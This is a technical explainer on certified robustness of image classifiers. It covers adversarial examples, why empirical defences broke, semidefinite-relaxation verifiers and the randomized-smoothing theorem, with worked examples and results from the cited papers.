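# Certified robustness of image classifiers: randomized smoothing and patch certificates, what they guarantee and what they cost

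## What does it mean to certify a classifier's prediction?

An image classifier's prediction is certified as robust when there is a proof, called a certificate, that no change to the image from a stated set would alter the predicted label. Researchers became interested in such proofs after finding that ordinary classifiers fail on images with changes too slight for a person to notice, and that most proposed defenses also failed when attacked carefully.

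An image classifier is a function f that takes the pixel values of a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has a red, a green and a blue value at each pixel, so f takes 150,528 numbers. Researchers usually scale these to lie between 0 and 1. Nearly all modern image classifiers are neural networks, which are functions with many adjustable numbers (weights) that a training procedure sets from labelled examples. Much of the research uses the same few labelled datasets: MNIST (small grey handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (colour pictures of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes) and ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 classes).

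### Adversarial examples

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) took pictures that a network labelled correctly, chose a wrong label for each, and used an optimiser to search for the smallest change that would produce that label. They measured the size of a change by its l2 norm, the square root of the sum of squared pixel changes. For every network and picture they tried, the search found an altered picture that was hard to tell from the original by eye. They named these pictures adversarial examples. One of their figures shows very slightly altered photographs of unrelated things, all of which the network AlexNet labels "ostrich".

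Random noise does far less harm than changes computed for a particular network. On MNIST, one network still labelled 51 percent of the digits correctly under noise so heavy that they were hardly readable. Changes about a sixteenth of that size, computed for the network, made it mislabel every digit.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) traced the effect to simple addition. A linear classifier multiplies each pixel value by a weight, adds up the results and gives one label if the total is positive and another if it is negative. Suppose it has 3,072 inputs (a CIFAR-10 picture), every weight is +1 or −1, and the total for some picture is 10. An attacker who moves every input by 0.0033 against the sign of its weight lowers the total by 3,072 × 0.0033, a little over 10, and the label flips. Each change is smaller than one brightness step in an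 ordinary 8-bit image file, which is 1/255, or about 0.0039. For the same change per pixel, the effect on the total grows with the number of pixels. The paper argues that neural networks behave linearly enough for the same attack to work on them. Its method computes the gradient (how the network's error responds to each pixel value) and moves every pixel one small step in the direction that raises the error. *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (Serban, Poll and Visser, 2020) surveys other explanations, but the one-step attack worked on a wide range of models whichever explanation is right.

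### Why testing against attacks was not enough

One remedy is adversarial training, which means attacking the network during training and teaching it the right labels for the altered pictures. When Goodfellow and colleagues did this on MNIST, the error rate under their one-step attack fell from 89.4 to 17.9 percent.

High accuracy against one attack can be weak evidence of robustness, though. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, trained a large CIFAR-10 network against the one-step attack alone. It labelled 90.3 percent of clean test pictures correctly and, oddly, 95.1 percent of the attacked ones. Under a stronger attack, which takes many small steps and pulls the picture back into the permitted set after each one, its accuracy fell to 0.0 percent.

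Mądry and colleagues define a network as robust at a picture x with true label y if its worst-case loss is small. This is the maximum of L(x + δ, y) over all permitted changes δ, where L measures how wrong the network is. An attack finds one δ, which gives only a lower bound on the maximum, so even if the attack fails, the maximum may be large at a δ it did not try. They restarted their multi-step attack from 100,000 random points around each of several pictures and always reached similar losses. This is decent evidence that similar attacks would not find a much higher loss, but they conceded that it does not rule out isolated points where the loss is far higher.

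Many other defences failed when they were tested again. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine from a single conference. Seven worked mainly by making the gradient useless to an attacker, for instance by passing the picture through a clean-up step that has no usable gradient. This step barely changes the picture, so the attacker can compute gradients as though the step did nothing, and average them over many iterations. This and similar methods broke six of the seven defences completely and one partly.

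Defenders then began to test against adaptive attacks, which are designed for the particular defence. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, got past all thirteen of the newer defences they examined, although the developers of almost all of them had already tested against adaptive attacks. In most cases, they reduced accuracy to that of an undefended model. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, counted over thirty peer-reviewed defences that later analysis had shown to be ineffective.

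Some defences have held up against attack. When Athalye and colleagues attacked the multi-step adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, the CIFAR-10 network kept 47 percent accuracy, in line with the 46 percent that Mądry and colleagues had reported. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) still lists adversarial training among the few defences that hold up in tests, though one that scales poorly with model size. So an empirical defence, one supported only by failed attacks, may well be good. But as Athalye and colleagues pointed out, a single working attack is enough to refute a defence, so a defender has to show that no attack can work. They left two defences out of their study because those came with proofs.

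### The certificate

Let x be a picture and A(x) the set of all altered pictures that the attacker could make from it. A certificate for the classifier f at x is a proof that

f(x') = f(x) for every x' in A(x).

The certificate doesn't depend on the attack method, so it covers an attacker who knows every weight of the network, as well as attacks that nobody has invented yet. The set of inputs over which the proof holds is called the certified region. If that region is a ball around x, its radius is called the certified radius.

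For the linear classifier, the l2 distance from x to the nearest point where the total is zero equals the absolute value of the total divided by the l2 norm of the weights. In the example, this distance is 10/√3,072, or about 0.18, which proves that no smaller change can flip the label. Neural networks have no such formula, and most research in the field is aimed at finding a substitute.

A certificate does not involve the true label either, so it can establish that a prediction is constant even when the prediction is wrong. A classifier that labels every picture "goldfinch" has a certificate at every picture for any set of changes, but on ImageNet, with its 1,000 classes, it would be right about one time in a thousand. Researchers therefore use labelled test pictures to check that the prediction is correct as well as constant. In *PatchCleanser*, Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021) write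 this stronger condition as D(x') = D(x) = y for every x' in A(x), where D is the defended model and y the true label. Certified accuracy is the share of test pictures that meet this condition.

Certified accuracy is a lower bound on accuracy under any attack within A, because every picture it counts is classified correctly under all such attacks. Running an actual attack gives an upper bound. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) reports an ImageNet result with 67 percent clean accuracy and 49 percent certified accuracy at an l2 radius of 0.5. The model classifies the pictures in the 18-point gap correctly when there is no attack, but they have no certificate at this radius, so an attacker might succeed on all of them or on none.

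A certified prediction that is correct for x can still be wrong for other images in A(x). Certified accuracy treats the label that people gave to x as the right answer for every x' in A(x), which holds only if no permitted change alters what the picture shows. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) tested this on an MNIST model with 87 percent certified accuracy against changes of up to 0.4 in every pixel value. They altered digits within that limit until human labellers read a different digit. The model mostly kept its old answer, as its certificates required. It agreed with the labellers on 60 percent of the pictures altered by a program and 12 percent of those altered by hand. The proofs were correct, but the permitted set was so large that it included images whose true label had changed. Enlarging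 a certified region is therefore an improvement only up to the point where the true label starts to change.

### Exact, conservative and probabilistic proofs

Certification methods differ in what it means when they fail to certify a prediction. An exact verifier takes a classifier, an image and a radius and determines whether any change to the image within that radius alters the label, so if it finds no certificate, an adversarial example exists. Exact verifiers use general-purpose solvers for logical constraints or integer programming, which have to work through the many on-off combinations of a network's internal units. Cohen and colleagues noted in 2019 that no exact method had worked on networks larger than about 100,000 activations, and that even those networks had to be trained in a way that limited what they could learn.

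A conservative verifier either certifies an image or declines to, and it may decline even when the prediction is robust. It typically computes an upper bound on how much the wrong labels could gain on the right one. If the right label stays ahead even at that bound, the certificate is valid. Otherwise the result is inconclusive, because the bound may be loose. Conservative methods can handle larger networks, but a low certified accuracy from one of them is ambiguous, because either a fragile classifier or a weak proof technique could cause it.

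Certificates also differ in how certain they are. Most are deterministic, but those of Cohen and colleagues hold only with high probability, because their method estimates a quantity from random samples and the estimate can be wrong. They set the chance of a false certificate to at most 0.001 per picture, which means at most 0.5 false certificates on average over the 500 ImageNet pictures they certified. This chance comes only from the defender's random sampling. Unless that sampling was unlucky, the certificate holds for every change within the radius, so an attacker gains nothing by trying more of them.

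### Small changes everywhere, or any change in one place

Everything so far depends on A(x), which expresses the threat model, the set of changes we assume the attacker can make. Two kinds of threat model dominate the literature on images.

In one, the attacker may alter every pixel, but only slightly overall. A(x) is then a ball, the set of all pictures within some radius of x. Under the l2 norm, the radius limits the total change, which the attacker can spread across many pixels or concentrate in a few. The l-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, so the radius limits each value separately, and the attacker may alter any number of them.

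In the other, the attacker can make any change within one contiguous region, called an adversarial patch. The defender assumes a maximum size for the patch but does not know its position. Patches are a concern for physical security because an attacker can print one and stick it on an object, whereas adding a faint pattern over the whole image requires access to the image itself.

Neither of these sets contains the other. A patch of 32 by 32 pixels covers about 2 percent of a 224-by-224 picture and contains 3,072 values. If every value changes from 0 to 1, the l2 norm of the change is √3,072, or about 55. Even on a uniformly mid-grey area, where no value can change by more than 0.5, the norm can reach 27.7. The largest radius in the ImageNet table of Cohen and colleagues is 3, at which their model's certified accuracy is 12 percent. A change of norm 3 can take at most nine values from 0 to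 1, which is three colour pixels, compared with the 1,024 pixels in the patch.

Conversely, an attacker can spread a change of l2 norm 3 evenly over all 150,528 values, changing each by about 0.008, or two brightness steps in an 8-bit file. Nobody would notice the change, and a patch would have to cover the whole picture to produce it. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, the radii that smoothing certifies are typically smaller than imperceptible changes.

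Patch certificates need a different argument from certificates for an l2 ball, one that uses the fact that most of the picture remains untouched. A ball wide enough to cover the patch would also include pictures on which the old label is wrong. For example, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues replaced the goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple by a change of l2 norm 19, and a hermit crab with a strawberry by one of 22.

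*Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* and *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples* (both Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) use semidefinite programming, a form of convex optimisation over matrices, to bound how much an l-infinity perturbation can change a small network's output. Cohen and colleagues add Gaussian noise to many copies of a picture, take the most frequent label and derive an l2 radius from its frequency. *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (Salman, Li and colleagues, 2019) keeps that kind of certificate and uses adversarial training to improve the underlying classifier. Two methods by Xiang and colleagues deal with patches. PatchGuard limits how many internal features a patch can reach, and PatchCleanser covers parts of the picture with masks until one of them hides the patch.

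## How did semidefinite relaxation certify small networks, and why did it not scale?

A linear classifier is easy to certify because changing a pixel by a given amount has the same effect on the score in every image. In a neural network, that effect depends on the rest of the image, so a bound has to hold for every image the attacker could produce. *Certified Defenses Against Adversarial Examples* (Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) derived such a bound for networks with one hidden layer.

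### From the margin to a quadratic problem

In a network of this kind, each of m hidden units takes a weighted sum of the d pixel values and applies a fixed activation function σ to it. The usual choice is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which returns the sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Each label's score is a weighted sum of the m hidden units' outputs, and the network predicts the label with the highest score.

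Take one wrong label, and let g(x) be its score minus the score of the right label. Then

g(x) = vᵀσ(Wx),

where the matrix W holds the first-layer weights and the vector v holds the difference between the two labels' second-layer weights. The attacker needs to make g positive, so the defender needs an upper bound on g(x') over the l-infinity ball of radius ε around x.

Consider the straight line from x to an altered picture x'. The change in g is the integral of the gradient's effect along this line, which stays inside the ball. Since no pixel value moves by more than ε,

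g(x') ≤ g(x) + ε · max ‖∇g‖₁,

where ‖·‖₁ is the sum of absolute values and the maximum runs over the whole ball. Some earlier defences had made the gradient small only at the training pictures themselves. The resulting networks curved sharply just beyond those pictures, and stronger attacks broke them. A maximum over the ball rules this out, but nobody knows how to compute it efficiently.

Raghunathan and colleagues replaced it with something larger and simpler. The gradient depends on the picture only through the slopes of the activation functions at the m hidden units. For a ReLU, the slope is 1 when the unit is on and 0 when it is off. They let the slopes take any values between 0 and 1, including combinations that no picture in the ball would produce. The problem is then to maximise

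tᵀ Wᵀ diag(v) s, with every entry of s in [0, 1] and every entry of t in [−1, 1].

Here s holds the slopes, diag(v) is the matrix with v on its diagonal, and t holds the signs that turn a sum into a sum of absolute values. The problem is quadratic because it multiplies unknowns together. It resembles MAXCUT, which asks how to divide the points of a graph into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them. MAXCUT is NP-hard, so an efficient exact algorithm is unlikely to exist. But Goemans and Williamson showed in 1995 that semidefinite programming approximates it well, and Raghunathan and colleagues followed their approach.

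### What the relaxation drops

We rescale s to run from −1 to 1 and stack 1, t and s into a single vector y of length D = d + m + 1. The quantity to maximise becomes ¼ yᵀMy, where the matrix M depends only on the network's weights. Each term of yᵀMy is an entry of M times a product of two entries of y. The quantity is therefore linear in the matrix of these products, P = yyᵀ.

A matrix P built in this way has diagonal entries of at most 1. It is also positive semidefinite, which means that zᵀPz is never negative for any vector z. Finally, it has rank one, which means that all its rows are multiples of a single row. The first two conditions describe a convex set, over which a solver can find the true maximum. The rank condition breaks convexity, so the relaxation drops it. Every P that met all the conditions is still available, so the maximum can only stay the same or rise. The wrong label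 therefore cannot win anywhere in the ball if

g(x) + (ε/4) · max ⟨M, P⟩ < 0,

where ⟨M, P⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries. A picture has a certificate when this inequality holds for every wrong label.

A small example shows how the relaxation can overshoot. Let three variables lie between −1 and 1, and maximise −(y₁y₂ + y₂y₃ + y₁y₃). The true maximum is 1, reached when two of the variables are 1 and the third is −1. The relaxation drops the rank condition, so all three products can equal −½ at once, as though the variables were unit vectors at 120 degrees to one another. Its maximum is therefore 1.5, which is a valid upper bound but 50 percent too high.

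Because the picture x does not appear in M, the defender solves one semidefinite program for each pair of labels, or 45 for the ten digits of MNIST, and can then certify any picture from its scores alone. Each program took about 10 minutes, and a whole model took about 8 hours. But the bound on the gradient covers every possible input, so it is loose for a network whose gradient is small only near real pictures.

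### Training the certificate with the weights

The bound was too loose to be useful on networks with ordinary training, so Raghunathan and colleagues made it part of the training objective. Solving a semidefinite program at every training step would be far too slow. But the maximisation over P has a dual, which is a minimisation with the same optimal value:

max ⟨M, P⟩ = min over c of [ D · λ⁺(M − diag(c)) + Σ max(cᵢ, 0) ],

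where c is a new vector of length D and λ⁺ is the largest eigenvalue, or 0 if all the eigenvalues are negative. Any choice of c gives a valid upper bound, even a poor one. Training can therefore adjust c alongside the network's weights, minimising the usual classification loss plus a multiple of the expression in brackets. The expensive part of each step is finding the top eigenvector of a matrix for each pair of labels, and they saved time by updating only nine of the 45 pairs at a step. The values of c that came out of training gave certificates almost as good as those from solving the programs in full.

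They also argued that it is safer to minimise an upper bound on the worst-case loss. Adversarial training minimises a lower bound, so it can settle on weights for which the attack happens to fail although the true worst case is bad. A loose upper bound overstates the worst-case loss, so training tends to move away from weights where the bound is loose.

On MNIST, a network with 500 hidden units mislabelled 4.2 percent of clean test digits. Its certificates proved that changing each pixel value by up to 0.1 could not raise the error above 35 percent, which is a certified accuracy of 65 percent. The multi-step attack of Mądry and colleagues raised the error to 16 percent, so the true worst-case error lies between 16 and 35 percent.

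They compared this with other networks of the same size. Two were trained with penalties on the overall size of their weights (the Frobenius and spectral norms), and the attack alone pushed the error of both above 35 percent. An adversarially trained network had only 11 percent error under attack, but its certified bound was far higher. The closest rival was Kolter and Wong's network, trained with a bound based on linear programming. It had 22 percent error under attack and a certified limit of 26 percent, which was a better guarantee than the semidefinite network's. Neither bound was useful on the network trained with the other. The semidefinite bound on Kolter and Wong's network was 93 percent, and the linear bound on the semidefinite network was 99 percent.

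### Deeper networks without special training

In their second paper, Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples*, set out to certify networks with any number of layers, including networks whose training had ignored the certificate. Instead of bounding the gradient, they wrote down the network's computation exactly. A ReLU with input x and output z satisfies z = max(x, 0) exactly when

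z ≥ 0, z ≥ x and z(z − x) = 0.

The equation forces z to be either 0 or x, and the inequalities select the larger. The limits on a pixel value, l ≤ x ≤ u, also become a quadratic constraint, (x − l)(x − u) ≤ 0. With such constraints for every unit in every layer, the worst-case margin is the optimal value of a problem whose terms are at most products of two variables. As in the earlier method, the relaxation drops the rank condition on P, which now holds the products of all pixel values and activations. In practice, the method also needs lower and upper limits on every hidden unit, which come from passing the pixel ranges through the network one layer at a time. Without these limits, it left over 90 percent of digits uncertified.

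Linear programming relaxes each ReLU separately, which can make its bound loose. In one of the paper's examples, two pixel values x₁ and x₂ range from −1 to 1, and two hidden units compute ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and ReLU(x₁ − x₂). The two outputs sum to at most 2, but the linear relaxation gives a bound of 3 because it lets both units exceed their true values at the same time. In the semidefinite relaxation, the matrix P links the units through their shared inputs, which lowers the bound to 1 + √2, or about 2.41. For a layer with random weights, the paper proves that the ratio of the linear bound to the semidefinite bound grows roughly as the square root of the layer's dimensions.

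The experiments used 1,000 MNIST test digits and changes of up to 0.1 in each pixel value. None of the three networks had been trained with the new bound. The table gives the percentage of digits on which an attack succeeded, followed by the percentage that each method failed to certify.

| Network | Attack succeeded | New semidefinite bound | Linear bound | Gradient bound of the first paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
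| One hidden layer, trained with the gradient bound | 15 | 20 | 97 | 35 |
| One hidden layer, trained with the linear bound | 18 | 20 | 22 | 93 |
| Three hidden layers, adversarially trained | 9 | 18 | 100 | not applicable |

The first row is the network from the first paper, with the same weights. A better proof reduced its certified error from 35 to 20 percent, so most of the earlier gap between attack and certificate came from a loose proof. The third row matters most for practice, because adversarial training was already the strongest empirical defence and the linear bound gave it no useful certificate at this radius. The digits that the new method failed to certify tended to be more fragile. Under attack, the right label still led by an average of 1.2 on those digits, compared with 4.5 on the certified ones, so a stronger attack might succeed on some of the uncertified digits.

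The linear bound does well in the second row because it is exact for any ReLU that stays on, or stays off, throughout the ball. Within the permitted changes to a typical digit, only 20 percent of the hidden units switch in the network trained with the linear bound, compared with 75 percent in the network trained with the gradient bound.

### When the relaxation is exact

Sometimes the best P has rank one even though the relaxation does not require it. The relaxation is then called tight, meaning that its value is the true worst case and P contains the altered picture that attains it. *On the Tightness of Semidefinite Relaxations for Certifying Robustness to Adversarial Examples* (Zhang, 2020) studies when this happens for a modified attack, in which the attacker looks for the smallest change that brings the network's final activations within a distance ρ of a chosen target.

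Zhang proved that the relaxation is tight for one hidden layer under fairly mild conditions. It tends to be loose only for intermediate values of ρ. For example, with a single neuron, a starting input of −1 and a target of 1, it is loose when 0.5 ≤ ρ < 1 and tight otherwise.

The semidefinite relaxation is usually loose for networks with several layers. It in effect replaces each number with a vector, and it is tight when all the vectors in the solution lie along one line. With one layer, the output vector is constrained to a ball, and the best point in the ball lies on that line. A second layer turns the ball into a hyperboloid, where points off the line can be as good or better. In Zhang's experiments on a small convolutional network (one that applies the same small filters across the image), the relaxation was tight in every case with one layer and in none with two or more.

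A loose bound can still be useful, and semidefinite relaxation certified 82 percent of digits on the network with three hidden layers. But Zhang's result makes it unlikely that the method could verify deep networks exactly.

### Why the cost grew so quickly

In the second method, P has one row and one column for every pixel value and every hidden unit, plus one more for the constant 1. For a 28-by-28 digit and 500 hidden units, P is 1,285 by 1,285, with about 826,000 distinct entries. Neither of the 2018 papers certified a network with more than 500 hidden units. The method also requires solving a new problem for each picture, which took about 25 minutes on a four-core processor, compared with 5 minutes for the linear bound. At that rate, certifying 1,000 digits would take 17 days. Standard solvers could not handle convolutional networks.

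*Enabling certification of verification-agnostic networks via memory-efficient semidefinite programming* (Dathathri, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2020) reports that the running time of the usual solvers grows with the sixth power of the number of neurons, and their memory use with the fourth power. Doubling the number of neurons therefore multiplies the time by 64 and the memory by 16. For a 224-by-224 ImageNet image, the pixel values alone would give the matrix P about 22.7 billion entries.

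Their own solver works on the dual problem, where it can stop as soon as the bound is good enough. It finds eigenvectors by running the network forwards and backwards without storing the matrix, so its memory use grows only in proportion to the number of neurons. On an adversarially trained convolutional network for MNIST, it certified 88 percent of digits at a radius of 0.1, compared with 1 percent for linear programming. For CIFAR-10, at a radius of 2/255 (two brightness steps), it certified 40 percent of images, compared with 6 percent. But Chiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SDP-CROWN*, still describe semidefinite methods as computationally impractical above about 10,000 neurons, even with the best solvers and hardware.

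### What verifiers can handle now

The leading verifiers now use bound propagation, which carries linear lower and upper bounds on the units through the network layer by layer. This is fast but works poorly for l2 changes, because the standard version encloses the l2 ball in a box whose corners are √n times the ball's radius from the centre, where n is the number of inputs. Chiu and colleagues used semidefinite programming to derive a tighter linear bound that adds only one parameter per layer.

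They tested the hybrid on a CIFAR-10 network with 65,000 neurons and 2.47 million weights, which they had trained to keep its output from changing sharply with its input. At an l2 radius of 8/255, the hybrid certified 63.5 percent of 200 test pictures, taking 73 seconds for each. Ordinary bound propagation certified 2.5 percent, and attacks showed that no method could certify more than 72.5 percent. The radius is very small, since changing one colour value of one pixel by eight brightness steps uses all of it. The full semidefinite relaxation was still much tighter where it could run. On a small MNIST network, it certified 53 percent of digits to the hybrid's 32.5 percent, but took about 18 minutes per digit instead of 2.5 seconds.

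*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that α,β-CROWN, which combines bound propagation with branch and bound, won the annual competition. When a bound is too loose, the program splits the problem into cases, such as a ReLU being on or off, and bounds each case separately. The test problems include VGG-16, an ImageNet classifier with 138 million weights, with changes to anything from a single pixel to the whole picture. Others use CIFAR-100 classifiers with up to 19 convolutional layers and allow 100 seconds per picture.

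The competition may include problems that no verifier can solve, and some of its networks are much weaker than those in ordinary use. The two vision transformers have only two or three layers and label about 60 percent of clean CIFAR-10 pictures correctly. The task is to certify them against changes of one brightness step. Ladner and colleagues still call the verification of neural networks an open problem. All these methods compute with the network's weights, so a larger network takes more computation to certify and often gets a looser bound, whereas randomized smoothing does not use the network's internals.

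## Which perturbations does Gaussian smoothing rule out, and why exactly those?

Randomized smoothing needs only the labels that a network gives to noisy copies of a picture. Cohen and colleagues proved that if the noise is Gaussian, the frequencies of these labels certify an l2 ball around the picture, and that the frequencies alone cannot certify anything larger.

### The smoothed classifier and its radius

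Take any classifier f as the base classifier. Let ε be a noise vector that adds to each of the d pixel values an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The smoothed classifier g returns the label that f is most likely to give to the noisy picture:

g(x) = the label c with the largest P(f(x + ε) = c).

Write pA for the probability of this label at x, and pB for the probability of the runner-up. The theorem states that g(x + δ) = g(x) for every change δ whose l2 norm is less than

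R = (σ/2) (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

Here Φ(t) is the probability that a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below t, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. Such a variable falls below 1.28 about 90% of the time, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28. With only two labels, pB = 1 − pA, and since Φ⁻¹(1 − p) = −Φ⁻¹(p), the formula shortens to R = σΦ⁻¹(pA). For a neural network, the defender can only estimate the two probabilities from samples, but the theorem still holds with a lower bound in place of pA and an upper bound in place of pB.

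With two labels and σ = 0.5, a label that wins 90 percent of the noisy copies has a certified radius of 0.64. At 99 percent the radius is 1.16, and at 99.9 percent it is 1.55. The radius is zero when the two labels tie and grows without limit as pA approaches 1. For a fixed pA, it is also proportional to σ, but heavier noise makes pictures harder to recognise, so pA falls as σ rises.

The theorem holds for every f, however large or irregular, which is why smoothing could reach ImageNet.

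### Why the worst case is a half-space

Suppose there are two labels, A and B, and f gives A to noisy copies of x with probability pA. If an attacker changes x to x + δ, the cloud of noisy copies moves by δ. Some copies leave the region where f outputs A, and others enter it. The smoothed classifier still outputs A as long as more than half of the moved cloud lies in that region. The defender doesn't know the region's shape, so the guarantee must hold even for the shape where the move lowers the probability of A the most.

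Begin by comparing how likely a noisy picture z is after the move and before it. For Gaussian noise, the ratio of the two densities is

exp( δᵀ(z − x)/σ² − ‖δ‖²/(2σ²) ).

The only part that depends on z is δᵀ(z − x), which measures how far z lies from x in the direction of δ. Points further along that direction gain probability from the move, and points further back lose it. The worst region for the defender should therefore contain the points that lose the most. This is the half-space

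S = { z : δᵀ(z − x) ≤ k },

which is everything on one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to δ. The number k is chosen so that S contains exactly pA of the original cloud.

To see that no other region is worse, let t be the density ratio on the boundary of S. The ratio is at most t inside S and more than t outside. Let T be any other region that contains at least pA of the original cloud. T leaves out some points of S, where the ratio is at most t, and adds some points outside S, where the ratio is more than t. If X is a noisy copy of x and Y a noisy copy of x + δ, it follows that

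P(Y in T) − P(Y in S) ≥ t · [P(X in T) − P(X in S)] ≥ 0.

So the moved cloud has at least as much probability in T as in S. This is a form of the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about the best way to tell which of two distributions a sample came from.

It remains to calculate how much of the moved cloud lies in S. Only the component of the noise along δ matters, and that component is normal with standard deviation σ, whatever the number of pixels. Before the move, S contains the copies whose component is at most σΦ⁻¹(pA). The move adds ‖δ‖ to every component, which leaves a share of

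Φ( Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖/σ ).

This is more than one half exactly when ‖δ‖ < σΦ⁻¹(pA), which is the theorem for two labels. For example, if σ = 0.5 and pA = 0.9, a change of norm 0.5 moves the cloud by one standard deviation, and A keeps at least Φ(1.28 − 1), or 61 percent, of the votes.

The noise is far larger than any change it protects against. On a 224-by-224 colour picture with σ = 0.5, a typical noise vector has an l2 norm of about σ√d, or 194, compared with a certified radius of 0.64. But the noise is spread over 150,528 independent directions, so its standard deviation along any one direction is only 0.5.

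With more than two labels, the same argument shows that a rival's share can rise to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(pB) + ‖δ‖/σ), so A stays ahead as long as ‖δ‖ is less than R in the general formula. If A has 90 percent of the votes and no rival has more than 2 percent, the radius at σ = 0.5 is 0.83 instead of 0.64. Cohen and colleagues set pB to 1 − pA, which gives the smaller radius, because they found that the votes A did not get usually went to a single runner-up.

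### In what sense the ball is exact

For any δ with norm greater than R, a base classifier that outputs A on one half-space and B on the opposite one can produce exactly the observed pA and pB at x, while its smoothed version changes its label at x + δ. The two probabilities can't distinguish this classifier from the real one, so no valid proof based only on these probabilities can include x + δ. This holds in every direction, so the certified region is exactly a ball.

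Gaussian noise goes with the l2 norm because its density depends only on the l2 length of the noise vector. The limit on the length of δ is therefore the same in every direction.

A particular classifier may be more robust than the theorem can prove. Cohen and colleagues give an example with a one-dimensional input. Let σ = 1, and let f return B between −0.64 and 0.64 and A everywhere else. At x = 0, f returns A for 52 percent of noisy inputs, so the certified radius is 0.05. But B is most likely at x = 0, because a shift in either direction moves the noise distribution away from B's interval. The smoothed classifier therefore returns A everywhere, and its true radius is infinite.

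For a two-class linear classifier, however, the bound is exact for every image. Each class already occupies a half-space, so smoothing leaves every label unchanged, and R equals the distance to the boundary. In the example with 3,072 weights of ±1 and a total of 10, smoothing with any σ gives a radius of 0.18, the same as the direct formula.

### The looser bounds that came before

Lecuyer and colleagues introduced the defence in 2018 under the name PixelDP and used it to train the first ImageNet classifier with certificates. Their proof borrows from differential privacy, a theory of how much a randomised computation can reveal about any one of its inputs. It gives an inequality of the form

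P(f(x + ε) = c) ≤ e^β · P(f(x + δ + ε) = c) + γ,

and the same with x and x + δ exchanged. The constants β and γ depend on ‖δ‖/σ. If A's lead at x is large enough to survive both inequalities, the label cannot change.

Li and colleagues then used the Rényi divergence, a family of measures of the difference between two distributions. The divergence of order α between the two Gaussian clouds is α‖δ‖²/(2σ²), and passing both clouds through f cannot increase it. Changing the label requires a minimum divergence that depends on pA and pB. For order 1, this minimum is −log(1 − (√pA − √pB)²), so no δ with ‖δ‖²/(2σ²) below it can change the label. Trying other orders gives a slightly larger radius.

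The table compares the three proofs for the same smoothed classifier with σ = 0.5 and pB = 1 − pA.

| pA | Lecuyer and colleagues | Li and colleagues | Cohen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.52 | 0.64 |
| 0.99 | 0.28 | 0.95 | 1.16 |

The differences come entirely from the proofs. The two older proofs reduce the relation between the clouds to a few numbers, which loses some information, whereas the half-space argument compares the clouds point by point.

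Divergences are still useful where this comparison is too hard. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, 2026) certifies models against attackers who tamper with the training data. Its defence takes random subsets of the data and adds noise to the features and labels, which produces a mixture of very many distributions. Sorting outcomes by their density ratio is rarely feasible for such a mixture, but its divergence can still be bounded one component at a time.

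### The same theorem as a limit on slope

Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) derived the theorem in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* by working out how fast a label's share of the votes can change as the image changes. Levine and colleagues published the same result that year.

A function is L-Lipschitz if moving the input by a distance r changes the output by at most L·r. Let p(x) be the share of noisy copies of x that get a particular label. Salman and colleagues first show that p is Lipschitz with constant √(2/π)/σ, about 0.8/σ. This already gives a certificate, because the input must move some distance before A's share and B's share can become equal. But the two shares differ by at most 1, so the radius from this bound cannot exceed 0.63σ, even if every noisy copy gets the same label.

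Their stronger result is that Φ⁻¹(p(x)) is Lipschitz with constant 1/σ. To prove it, they consider a tiny step in a direction u and find which base classifier with share p would make that share rise fastest. It is again a half-space perpendicular to u. For σ = 1, its share rises at the rate φ(Φ⁻¹(p)), where φ is the standard normal density. This is also the slope of Φ at the point Φ⁻¹(p), and dividing the rate by the slope shows that Φ⁻¹(p) rises at a rate of at most 1.

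The theorem holds because a change δ can lower Φ⁻¹ of A's share by at most ‖δ‖/σ and raise Φ⁻¹ of B's share by at most the same amount. The two values therefore cannot meet while 2‖δ‖/σ is less than Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB), which is the same as ‖δ‖ < R.

This version is more general than a statement about votes, because it holds for the average under noise of any function with values between 0 and 1. A defender can apply it to a network's confidence scores or to an error rate. If the average at x is p, then the average at any point within distance r lies between Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ) and Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + r/σ). *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) applies these limits to the rate at which a faster substitute for a certificate wrongly approves a prediction.

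### Noise for other norms

*Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (Yang, Duan et al., 2020) worked out which noise suits which norm. Suppose, for example, that the noise is uniform over some region around x. When the attacker shifts x, the region shifts too, and a label's share can change by at most the fraction of the region that no longer overlaps the original. The best shape for the noise is therefore the one that loses the least overlap under the worst permitted shift.

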